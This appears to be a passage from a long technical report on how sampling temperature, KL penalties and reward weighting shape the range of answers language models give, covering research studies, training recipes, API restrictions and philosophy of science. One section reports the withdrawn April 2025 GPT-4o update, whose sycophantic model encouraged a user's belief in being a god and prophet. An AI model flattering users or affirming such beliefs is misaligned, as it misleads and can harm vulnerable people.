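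Ordinary models may also contain more information about the range of opinion than their answers show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that when researchers ask a model to state in words how a group's opinions divide, its estimate is closer to the human split than its answer probabilities are. The paper's method, which uses both the stated estimate and the answer probabilities, outperformed temperature scaling.

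### Sameness across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, at T = 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 is an exact match. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models may not restore variety either. When the researchers raised T to 2 and used min-p sampling, which removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

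Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, a very old human metaphor.

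Neither study isolates the effect of temperature. Jiang and colleagues changed the cutoff along with T, and Schaeffer and colleagues kept T at 1 and reworded the prompt. Asking for unexpected imagery, for example, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tested this more directly by putting 100 opinion questions to seven chat models. Raising T from 0.7 to 1 had a negligible effect on the range of opinions each model produced. Telling the model in one sentence that it had a particular occupation, and varying the occupation, widened the range about 2.5 times as much as the best low-cost alternative. Yao measured the range of opinions but not whether each appeared as often as it does among people.

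### Training on rarer answers

Developers can also encourage variety by changing which answers they train on. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula and β = 0.1 but pairs different answers for comparison. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO might train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Diverse Preference Optimization instead trains it to prefer the most unusual of the high-scoring answers to the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

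The researchers tested this by asking a Llama model with eight billion parameters to invent random people. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Across names, cities and occupations, distinct values averaged 24% of the original model's valid outputs. This fell to 9% after DPO that used fresh answers throughout training, and rose to 54% with the new method. All three received similar quality scores from a reward model. Raising T on the original model instead sharply reduced quality. In another test, where models listed five words for a story, one version of the method produced 75% more variety than DPO, with 6% lower quality.

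The developer must choose how far below the top score an answer can fall and still count as good. Lanchantin and colleagues express this limit, ρ, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose the warm answer scores 1, the blunt one 0 and a useless one −3. At ρ = 10%, only the warm answer counts as good. At ρ = 30%, the blunt answer also counts, and if it is rarer, the model trains on it instead. So ρ helps determine whether the model keeps giving a less popular answer, as α does in Soft Preference Learning. But Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 is meant to reflect the judges' votes, whereas this method favours rare answers among the acceptable ones, whether 27% of people want them or 1%.

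### One answer at T = 0 or many at T = 1

Temperature also affects how well a test describes a model. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 60% on every question of a multiple-choice test. It scores 100% at T = 0 and averages 60% at T = 1. If it instead gives the correct letter 40% and one wrong letter 60%, it scores 0% at T = 0 and averages 40% at T = 1. A single answer at T = 0 shows which answer is most likely, while many answers at T = 1 show how often users would get each one. Slocum and colleagues' mathematics results start at T = 1, so they don't show how much scores at T = 0 and T = 1 differ in practice.

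Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured a similar gap for refusals. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests five times at each temperature. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. On average, the five labels were not all the same for 7.8% of requests at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. For one of the models, a single response matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1.

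Some of this inconsistency arose because the judge occasionally labelled identical responses differently. The models' responses also varied at T = 0, probably because of small numerical differences in the computation. Full help was least common at T = 1 (3.0% of responses), though Larsen suspects this is because the text was less coherent. Other research has found that high temperatures can weaken refusals, according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026).

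Researchers know much less about current frontier models. Larsen warns that larger models may behave differently, and Slocum and colleagues used seven-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. Survey researchers have tested newer models. However, Kumagae and Kaneko used small versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 in their main experiments and tested stronger versions only in a separate comparison. They also found that more reasoning before each answer moved two models' answers closer to those of typical respondents, so results from models that answer immediately may not apply to models that reason at length.

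Rare failures are hard to detect with a small sample. If a model answers a request dangerously 1% of the time at T = 1, a tester who samples five responses has only a 4.9% chance of seeing a dangerous one. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 responses. A test at T = 0 would probably never reveal the problem, yet a service that answered the request a million times at T = 1 would give about 10,000 dangerous answers.

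Running the service at T = 0 would avoid most of those answers, provided the most likely answer is safe. If it isn't, nearly every user gets the same bad answer. A low temperature also removes harmless variety, including the blunt advice that 27 of the 100 judges wanted. An operator who raises T to preserve that advice accepts more failures of other kinds, because the same setting applies to every token the model draws.

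## Published training recipes: how developers choose the values

A training recipe is a published description of how a team trained a model. Most recipes list the KL coefficient in an appendix, next to settings such as the learning rate. Many give only the number, though some teams explain their choice in a sentence about test scores, stable training, speed or memory.

### From a target distance to a fixed coefficient

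Ziegler and others, who first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, didn't fix a value of β. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, they chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target)/target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2.

β rises when the policy has moved beyond the target and falls when it hasn't reached it. Each step changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. Lambert explains that runs with different random seeds then end at the same distance from the reference policy, which makes experiments comparable.

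A target of this kind limits what the votes can affect. Suppose the running example were the only prompt, with an evenly split reference policy and b̂ = 1. A KL divergence of 0.1 then means the policy gives the warm answer 72% of the time. The controller would reach that share by settling at β = 3.1 if 95% of judges preferred the warm answer, and at β = 0.21 if only 55% did. The votes would determine which answer gained, and the target would set the size of the gain. In real training the target applies to an average over many prompts, so answers with larger majorities still gain more.

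*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) still uses this controller on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, with a starting β of 0.01 and a target of 0.1. In a separate experiment with a length-based reward, it fixes β at 0.0001. Most developers have returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty. Hugging Face included the controller in TRL, its widely used open-source training library, but later removed it.

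The InstructGPT team added a second safeguard. As Lambert describes, its training objective also rewarded the model for giving high probability to documents like those from its initial training:

E[r] − β · KL + γ · (average log-probability of the documents).

Like β, the coefficient γ helps determine how much of the original model remains after training. The developers added it to "fix the performance regressions" they had measured on "public NLP datasets", which are standard tests of language ability. These tests would not have revealed a loss of minority opinions.

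### Values in recent recipes

Many detailed recipes from 2025 and 2026 are for reasoning models and use GRPO or a variant of it. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings for reproducing several of them, including the models DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 and the training methods DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Lite PPO and GSPO. For GSPO, which comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, Hugging Face takes the value of β from a comment on GitHub.

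Lambert reports the choices behind two families of open models, GLM and Kimi, and behind TMax, a training recipe Lambert helped write for agents that work in a computer terminal.

Three other recipes show the range of applications. *RECIPE* (2026) trains models to plan the steps of practical tasks from instructional videos. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Indian university entrance exams. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) studies unusually long training runs for reasoning models.

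In the table, a dash means that the list or appendix containing the value gives no reason for it.

| Year | Recipe | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and others | Adjusted to reach a target | Comparable experiments |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | — |
| 2025 | INTELLECT-2 | 0.001 | — |
| 2025 | DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Lite PPO, GSPO | 0 | — |
| 2025 | Brown and colleagues | 0.05 | — |
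| 2025 | *Scaling Up RL* | Above 0 | Stability and variety |
| 2026 | *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* | 0.0001, or adjusted from 0.01 | — |
| 2026 | *RECIPE* | 0.04 | — |
| 2026 | Kaddour | 0.04 | Stability |
| 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 0 | Best test scores |
| 2026 | Rastogi and colleagues | 0 | GPU memory |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | 0 | Faster improvement |
| 2026 | TMax | 0 | Higher reward |
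| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 0 | — |

These values can't be ranked by how cautious they are, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward scores. Brown and colleagues used 0.05 with three different reward models, for film reviews, summaries and dialogues. Unless those reward models share a scale, the same number imposed three different penalties. Similarly, *RECIPE* uses 0.04 both for models that start from supervised training on examples and for models that skip it, so the same coefficient ties each group to a different reference policy.

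The table also provides little information about contested questions of taste. DeepSeek-R1's developers, for example, ended its training with a stage based on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Hugging Face offers its settings for the reasoning-focused stages, where a program can check the answers. To know how strongly the final stage amplified majority preferences, a reader would need that stage's β and reward scale.

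### Why developers keep or remove the penalty

Developers copy some values from earlier work. *BFS-PO* (2026), a method for making reasoning models more concise, uses the settings suggested by DAPO's developers in all its DAPO experiments, and DAPO has no KL penalty. Other values were probably copied without acknowledgment. For example, *RECIPE* and Kaddour both use a KL coefficient of 0.04, which was TRL's original default for GRPO. Kaddour explains that GRPO collapsed on the string-reversal task without a penalty, which is a good reason to include one but would support many values besides 0.04.

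Other teams tested alternatives. Xu and colleagues chose zero because it gave the best first-attempt scores of the three values they tried. In the clearest trade-off in the table, the TMax team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and it chose the higher reward. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".

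*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping the KL penalty. A model that settles too early on a few ways of solving problems stops discovering new ones. The paper reports that changing the sampling temperature and using DAPO's techniques slowed this loss of variety, but that a KL penalty worked better and was more stable. It also responds to the argument that the penalty should be removed because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. According to the paper, this often applies to models that have had no supervised training on examples, whereas a model that already reasons well has more to lose by moving away.

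In long runs, however, the penalty can come to dominate training and leave little room for further improvement. *Scaling Up RL* therefore resets the reference policy during training. Each reset returns the distance to zero, so the model can move further from its starting point for the same penalty. As with the repeated training described earlier, the effective coefficient is lower than the published β.

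Rastogi and colleagues dropped the penalty because they didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference policy. They trained a model with 21 billion parameters on two H100 graphics processors. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of the model would take about 42 gigabytes.

Rastogi and colleagues might have been able to avoid this problem because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additions to them, in this case 0.15% of the total. Temporarily switching off the additions would have recovered the reference policy from the copy already in memory, though it would have required extra computation. They instead trained for about 6,000 steps without a penalty. When progress stalled, they merged several earlier versions of the model to keep training stable.

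Removing the penalty may also do less damage than the formula for the best policy suggests. Lambert cites a 2026 paper by Shenfeld and others, which found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original model. The paper also found that the amount a model forgot closely tracked its KL divergence from the original model on the new task (R² = 0.96).

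Training agents has created a different stability problem. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and developers often use one program to generate the agent's text and another to train on it. Small numerical differences between the programs can add up. In the TMax experiments, instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew in tasks with more than ten. Developers now often limit how far the policy in training can differ from the one that generated the text, for instance by ignoring tokens whose probabilities differ too much. This stabilizes each update but doesn't keep the model near its original reference policy.

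None of the reasons in the table concerns whose preferences a value of β serves. That is understandable when a mathematics checker supplies the scores, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But the same reasons could lead a team to choose the same value when human judges supply the scores. A developer short of memory would drop the penalty in either case, and with human judges, dropping it takes majority amplification to its extreme.

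### Library defaults

A developer who doesn't set β gets whatever value the training library's maintainers chose. Hugging Face changed the default in its TRL library from 0.04 to 0 in 2025, between version 0.14.0 (*GRPO Trainer*) and version 0.22.1 (*TRL documentation*). Other libraries' defaults still differ, as Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* and EasyDeL's source code show. Lambert also gives the value in open-instruct, which the Allen Institute for AI uses to train its open Tulu and Olmo models.

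| Library | β for GRPO | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.14.0 | 0.04 | — |
| TRL 0.22.1 | 0 | Studies found the penalty inessential |
| Unsloth | 0 | Less memory, faster training |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | — |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | — |

In a later version of TRL, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page explains that several recent studies had shown the penalty to be "not essential for training with GRPO", and that leaving it out had become common practice. The studies it names trained reasoning models, and their evidence is about mathematics. But the default of leaving the penalty out applies to everyone who uses the trainer, so developers also lose that safeguard when they use a reward model trained on human preferences, as an example in the older documentation does.

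A default justified by common practice can also reinforce that practice. Each team that leaves β at 0 and publishes its results adds another recipe without a penalty, whether or not it considered using one.

TRL records the KL divergence only if β is above 0, so a developer who accepts the default of 0 no longer sees how far the model has moved. Developers can still track the divergence without penalizing it, as they did over about a million attempts in an Olmo run with β = 0 that Lambert shows. By default, TRL also makes only one update from each batch of answers, which means that clipping, GRPO's other safeguard, has no effect. With neither the penalty nor clipping in effect, the learning rate and the length of the run are the main limits on how far the model moves.

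### Judges, combined scores and training temperature

Developers disclose even less about the other three numbers in their recipes. They don't need b̂ for reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, because no human judge compares the answers. They usually leave b̂ at its unstated default of 1 when they train models on preferences.

Developers make related choices when they prepare the preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped tied answers when it trained InstructGPT's reward model. In its 2022 work, Anthropic left out comparisons in which the judge had only the weakest preference, and it weighted the rest equally. Both companies thus removed evidence of near-indifference, which Saravanan and colleagues found useful for distinguishing random choices from firm disagreement.

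Meta's Llama 2 used the strength of preferences instead of discarding it. As Lambert explains, its developers subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

The margin is larger when annotators rated the chosen answer as much better, so the reward model has to separate the two scores further. Suppose the developers of the running example applied a margin of 1 to every vote. With 73 votes for the warm answer and 27 for the blunt one, the best-fitting gap would rise from 1.0 to 1.64. With β = 1 and an even reference policy, the model would then give the warm answer 84% of the time instead of 73%. The margin would therefore amplify the majority's preference, and a developer could publish b̂ and β without disclosing it.

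TRL also has a default for combining scores. If a developer supplies several reward functions, version 0.14.0 adds their scores, and later versions let the developer weight each function. A sum ranks answers in the same order as an average, so it corresponds to an infinite aggregation temperature, τ.

Rastogi and colleagues instead multiply two scores, one for correctness and one for format. A zero on either score makes the total zero, even if the other is perfect. Taking the lowest score would have the same effect, but averaging would not. The format score is highest when the final answer has at least 500 characters and makes up 30% to 70% of the output. A correct 200-character answer within that percentage range earns 0.6 instead of 1.

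The team says it included the format score because students need explanations, and earlier versions of the model often gave a correct answer without enough explanation. It justifies the KL coefficient by the memory capacity of two processors. The team does not explain why the threshold for the format score should be 500 characters.

The sampling temperature, T, determines which answers the model generates during training and therefore which ones the reward can reinforce. TRL 0.14.0 set it to 0.9 by default, the Lite PPO recipe uses 0.99, and Rastogi and colleagues use 1. They also test the model at T = 1, averaging over four answers to each question.

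The temperature also helped determine which exam answers counted as correct. Many of the original answer keys contained errors, so Rastogi and colleagues had another model solve each question at T = 1 and kept the question if any solution agreed with the key. The model made one attempt, then four more and then sixteen more if none had matched. This retained about 92% of the questions. If a key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in 21 attempts, so the filter would probably keep the question. Near T = 0 the filter would almost certainly remove it, provided the model's most likely answer differed from the key.

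### What the largest developers disclose

Chalkidis examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The documents date from March 2022 to August 2025. Chalkidis graded each family's documentation from 0 to 4 on each of ten questions, such as who chose the training objectives, how the company recruited annotators and what happened when objectives conflicted.

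Only GPT, Claude and Llama had high-quality early documentation, and developers disclosed much less or nothing about later releases. The documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4 doesn't say whether or how their developers used human preference data. Chalkidis suggests several explanations, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI-generated preferences.

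None of the ten questions is about β, T or any other coefficient, so the survey can't show whether a company published them. But a reader couldn't tell whom a published β favours without knowing whose preferences the reward model was trained on. The survey also doesn't cover documentation released after August 2025.

The early papers were more open about whose judgment mattered. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and those of a specific group of labelers. They also reported that labelers put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In Anthropic's 2022 work, developers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then adjusted the weight of each to manage the tension between them.

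These weights are closer than any reported β to an explicit choice about which outcomes should matter more. But Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify how they rank conflicting objectives. For three of the six families, the documentation doesn't identify who chose the objectives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and soon withdrew it because the model had become extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Lambert describes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Its response described this as "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the belief instead of questioning it.

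Lambert explains that training can reinforce such behaviour when preference data gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. This weighting is part of the reward and affects which responses score higher; it is separate from the KL coefficient.

To see how the two interact, suppose an accurate answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for supportiveness, a flattering answer scores the reverse, and the reference policy produces each answer half the time.

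| Weight on supportiveness | Flattering answers at β = 1 | Flattering answers at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 88% |

At β = 0.1, moving a fifth of the total weight from accuracy to supportiveness makes flattery the usual answer. A higher β makes the change much smaller, but at any β the 60% weight on supportiveness makes flattery more common than in the reference policy, so correcting that requires changing the weight.

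## API documentation: who may set the sampling temperature

Most businesses and researchers who use a commercial language model send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). They can't change b̂, τ or β, because the developer chose those numbers before or during training. But for years they could set the sampling temperature, T, by adding a line to each request. Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withdrawn that option from most of their new models.

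### From a free choice to a fixed value

Requests could often set two cutoffs, top-k and top-p, as well as T. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, keeps tokens from the most probable down until their probabilities add up to p. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and p is 0.5, the model can pick only the first or the second.

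OpenAI first restricted T on its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a developer who set T = 0.2 in a request got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported" and posted it in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Another user in the thread listed o1, o3 and o4 as earlier model families with the same restriction.

In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving T at its default of 1. Users of Gemini 3.5 Flash later asked on Google's forum why they could no longer adjust T and top-p, in the thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*. One user replied that the API still accepted both. In July 2026, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore the two settings, and announced that future generations would return an error instead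 of ignoring them.

Anthropic moved more abruptly. In 2025, it let developers set T or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. AWS's page *Claude Opus 4.7* dates that model's launch to April 16, 2026, and lists T among the settings it no longer supports. On Anthropic's own API, any value other than the default returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the same rule for Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and Anthropic kept it for Opus 5 in July. In August, the company also removed T from the standard methods of its Python library. Python developers who want to set T on an older model that still accepts it now need an older version of the library or another way to send the request.

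### The newest models

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave T out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove T and top-p unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so their users can't set T at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it, so their users have to choose between reasoning and control over T. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention GPT-6.2 Astra, but if that model lacks "none" as GPT-6 Astra does, its users can't set T either.

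Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove T. The July announcement covered all future Gemini releases, so Gemini 4 should ignore or reject T.

| Date | Model | What happens if a request sets T |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Error unless T = 1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Works, but Google advises T = 1 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Error unless T is the default |
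| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Error unless T is the default |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | API ignores it |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Error unless T is the default |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not supported |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Some values return an error |

With open-weight models such as Google's Gemma family, by contrast, anyone who has the parameters and enough computing power can run the model at any temperature. EmpirioLabs, which hosts one Gemma model, lets users set T anywhere from 0 to 2, with defaults of T = 1 and top-p = 0.95 (*Gemma 4 26B A4B*). These are the host's defaults, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the same values for that closed model, where users cannot change them.

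The fixed top-p also affects which answers people see. Suppose a trained model gives probability 0.96 to the token that opens a warm answer and 0.04 to the one that opens a blunt answer. At T = 1 with no cutoff, one user in 25 would get the blunt answer. With top-p at 0.95, the warm opening reaches the threshold on its own, and nobody gets the blunt one. So even with T fixed at 1, users may not see every answer the trained model could give.

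### Stated and unstated reasons

Google gives the most specific reason. It says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature of 1, and that a lower value may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This is plausible, since always taking the most probable token is a known cause of repetitive loops. A possible explanation is that Google trained the model on reasoning generated at or near T = 1, so a lower value produces text unlike its training data, but Google doesn't say this, and its guide includes no measurements. The warning also gives no reason to rule out values above 1.

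Anthropic recommends guiding the model with written instructions instead, and points out that T = 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. That is a reason not to rely on T = 0, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the setting. OpenAI gives no reason in its GPT-6 guide. A user in the GPT-5 thread suggested that people needn't worry about temperature with a reasoning model, and others asked why not. Their question is fair, because a reasoning model still selects each token from a set of probabilities.

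Watermarking may be another motive, though this is conjecture. Anthropic has signed a European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and it embeds a hidden statistical pattern in Claude's text. Raschka explains in *Claude text watermarking* that a secret key influences which tokens the system samples, and that many of these choices together form a detectable pattern. A very low temperature would presumably leave the key little influence, because the system would almost always choose the most probable token.

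Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a request changes T, top-p or top-k. It gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 or later models. Fixing T therefore makes watermarking more dependable, but Anthropic hasn't said it fixed T for that reason. Watermarking can't explain the whole trend, since Google's stated concern was reasoning quality.

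### Effort levels and written instructions

All three companies let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic call this setting effort, and Google calls it the thinking level. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 each have five levels, from low to max, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has low, medium and high. Anthropic describes effort as trading off capability against speed and cost, and Google describes its levels similarly.

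None of these descriptions mentions randomness. A model at high effort might write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and T would still determine how randomly it picked each one. Changing the effort can change the mix of answers as a side effect, as it did in Kumagae and Kaneko's survey experiments, but a developer can't use effort to ask for more or less variety, as they could with T. Anthropic also warns that lowering effort on Opus 5 reduces the model's thinking without reliably shortening the visible answer.

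Written instructions can replace some uses of T. Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules for their task. A rule such as "always give blunt advice" would settle the choice between warm and blunt answers, probably more firmly than a low T. Rules work less well when the developer doesn't know the right answer in advance. If a model gives "complaint" and "question" similar probabilities as labels for a customer's message, a rule about format won't make it produce the same label every time.

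Asking for a particular mix of answers is also hard. A model told to be blunt 27% of the time usually has no record of its replies to other users, so it can't keep count. The developer's program could instead add "be blunt" to a random 27% of requests. This gives much more precise control than T did, but the developer must already know the options and decide how often each should appear. For a wider range of opinions, instructions may be the better tool, as Yao's experiments with assigned occupations suggest.

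### What users object to

Developers on public forums have complained most concretely about repeatability. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to replace the "deterministic-ish" output that T = 0 had provided, and argued that Anthropic should have announced the change before launch day.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort 1,000 messages into two categories, and the model gives the more likely label a probability of 95% each time. If the company runs the job twice at T = 1, about 95 messages will get different labels. At T = 0, almost none would. As Larsen's tests of smaller models also suggest, an application can lose a lot of consistency even if consistency was never guaranteed.

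Users of GPT-5 disagreed about whether to raise or lower the temperature. One expected the model's outputs to be more alike than ever, which they said would be "terrible for writing content", and also missed the presence penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing tokens. Another thought the default temperature was far too high and blamed it for odd, nonsensical writing. Both could be right about their own work, and no single default would satisfy them.

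A Gemini user argued that T and top-p need to be lower the longer a conversation gets, and so considered Gemini 3.5 Flash unsuitable for long chats. Google, by contrast, warns against low temperatures, which it associates with looping. Neither offers a comparison of long conversations at different temperatures. A few forum posts also can't show how many developers ever changed T, or how many noticed when they no longer could.

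### Testing from outside

On these models, outside researchers can't repeat most of the temperature experiments described earlier. They also can't check Google's reason for the restriction on the models it now covers. Anyone with API access could measure whether Gemini 3 Pro looped more often at T = 0.5, but only Google can do this for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Ignoring a temperature setting can do more harm than rejecting it with an error. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores T for Claude Sonnet 5, whereas Anthropic's own API would reject a non-default value. A researcher who tested the model through OpenRouter at T = 0, 0.5 and 1 would collect three samples at the same temperature and might conclude that temperature has no effect. A simple check is to send the same open-ended prompt many times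 at T = 0. If the replies vary as much as they do with no setting, the service has probably ignored T.

If researchers could see the model's token probabilities, they could calculate the effect of any T on a single-token answer without changing the setting. But according to OpenAI's guide, developers have to remove both T and the options that return these probabilities when reasoning is on.

That leaves repeated sampling at the fixed temperature, which can be expensive. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. At T = 0, one request would almost always return the more probable answer. At T = 1, a researcher needs about 65 requests to have a 95% chance that the more probable answer appears more often. With reasoning models, even a very large sample can't show how the model would answer at another temperature, because T affects every token of the reasoning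 that leads to the answer.

Fixed settings have one advantage for safety testing. Researchers test the model at the same temperature its users get, so they can't miss rare dangerous answers by testing only at T = 0. But they also can't raise T to see whether unusual failures become more common, or lower it to see whether a failure is the model's most likely answer or an unlucky draw.

Older models that accept T offer a partial alternative, but they are disappearing from the ordinary API. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30. Researchers can apply to keep using the first three through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. In its notes, Anthropic describes the program as a way to reach retired models and doesn't mention any way to set T on current ones.

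## Philosophical arguments: when a technical setting is a value judgment

A team that drops the KL penalty to save memory probably hasn't thought about whose preferences the model will serve, so it may seem odd to call the decision a value judgment. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about a similar case, in which a scientist must decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough.

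### How sure is sure enough?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that value judgments are part of scientific reasoning itself, not just of choosing what to study. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

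Decision theory turns this into a formula. Accepting a hypothesis is better on average if its probability exceeds

cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting).

If selling a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, the probability that a batch is safe must exceed 99.9% to justify selling it. If shipping faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is 80%. We can estimate the probability from evidence, but the threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

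Rudner argued that sound reasoning requires these judgments, even if scientists make them out of habit and don't notice. Many scientists use a conventional significance level such as 5%, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels. Someone who leaves β at a library's default is in much the same position as these scientists.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a physician wants to give a polio vaccine to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to monkeys. The same evidence might justify injecting the monkeys but not the children, so no single verdict suits both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist tell both the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each decide.

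Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who announces a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. One was that physics books present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching probabilities. Jeffrey also noted that in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory, someone has to choose the formula that converts evidence into probabilities, and that Carnap described this choice as a practical decision.

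In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) extended Rudner's argument to choices made during research. One example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, who gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 disagreed so often that they resorted to majority votes. Counting a borderline growth as cancer could lead to needlessly strict regulation, while not counting it could harm public health. A regulator who sees only the final count can't weigh those risks, so Jeffrey's division of labour fails.

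Douglas thinks values may only help researchers decide which mistakes to risk when the evidence is uncertain. Values should not replace evidence, so a researcher should not see a tumour just because they want to see one. Douglas also observes that researchers usually take their significance level from tradition or a software package.

### Two values of β

The same reasoning applies to β. Suppose a developer has votes on many prompts, and on each prompt 80% of the judges prefer the same answer. The minority is mistaken on a fraction f of the prompts, such as one about the boiling point of water, and has a different taste on the rest. The developer knows f but not which prompts are which. The reference policy is evenly split, b̂ is 1, and the developer is choosing between β = 1 and β = 0.1.

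On every prompt, the model gives the minority's answer 20% of the time at β = 1 and almost never at β = 0.1. Let w be the harm done by a wrong answer, and m the harm done each time the model withholds an answer that would have reflected the minority's share. The average harm is then 0.2 · f · w at β = 1 and about 0.2 · (1 − f) · m at β = 0.1. The lower β is better if

f > m/(m + w).

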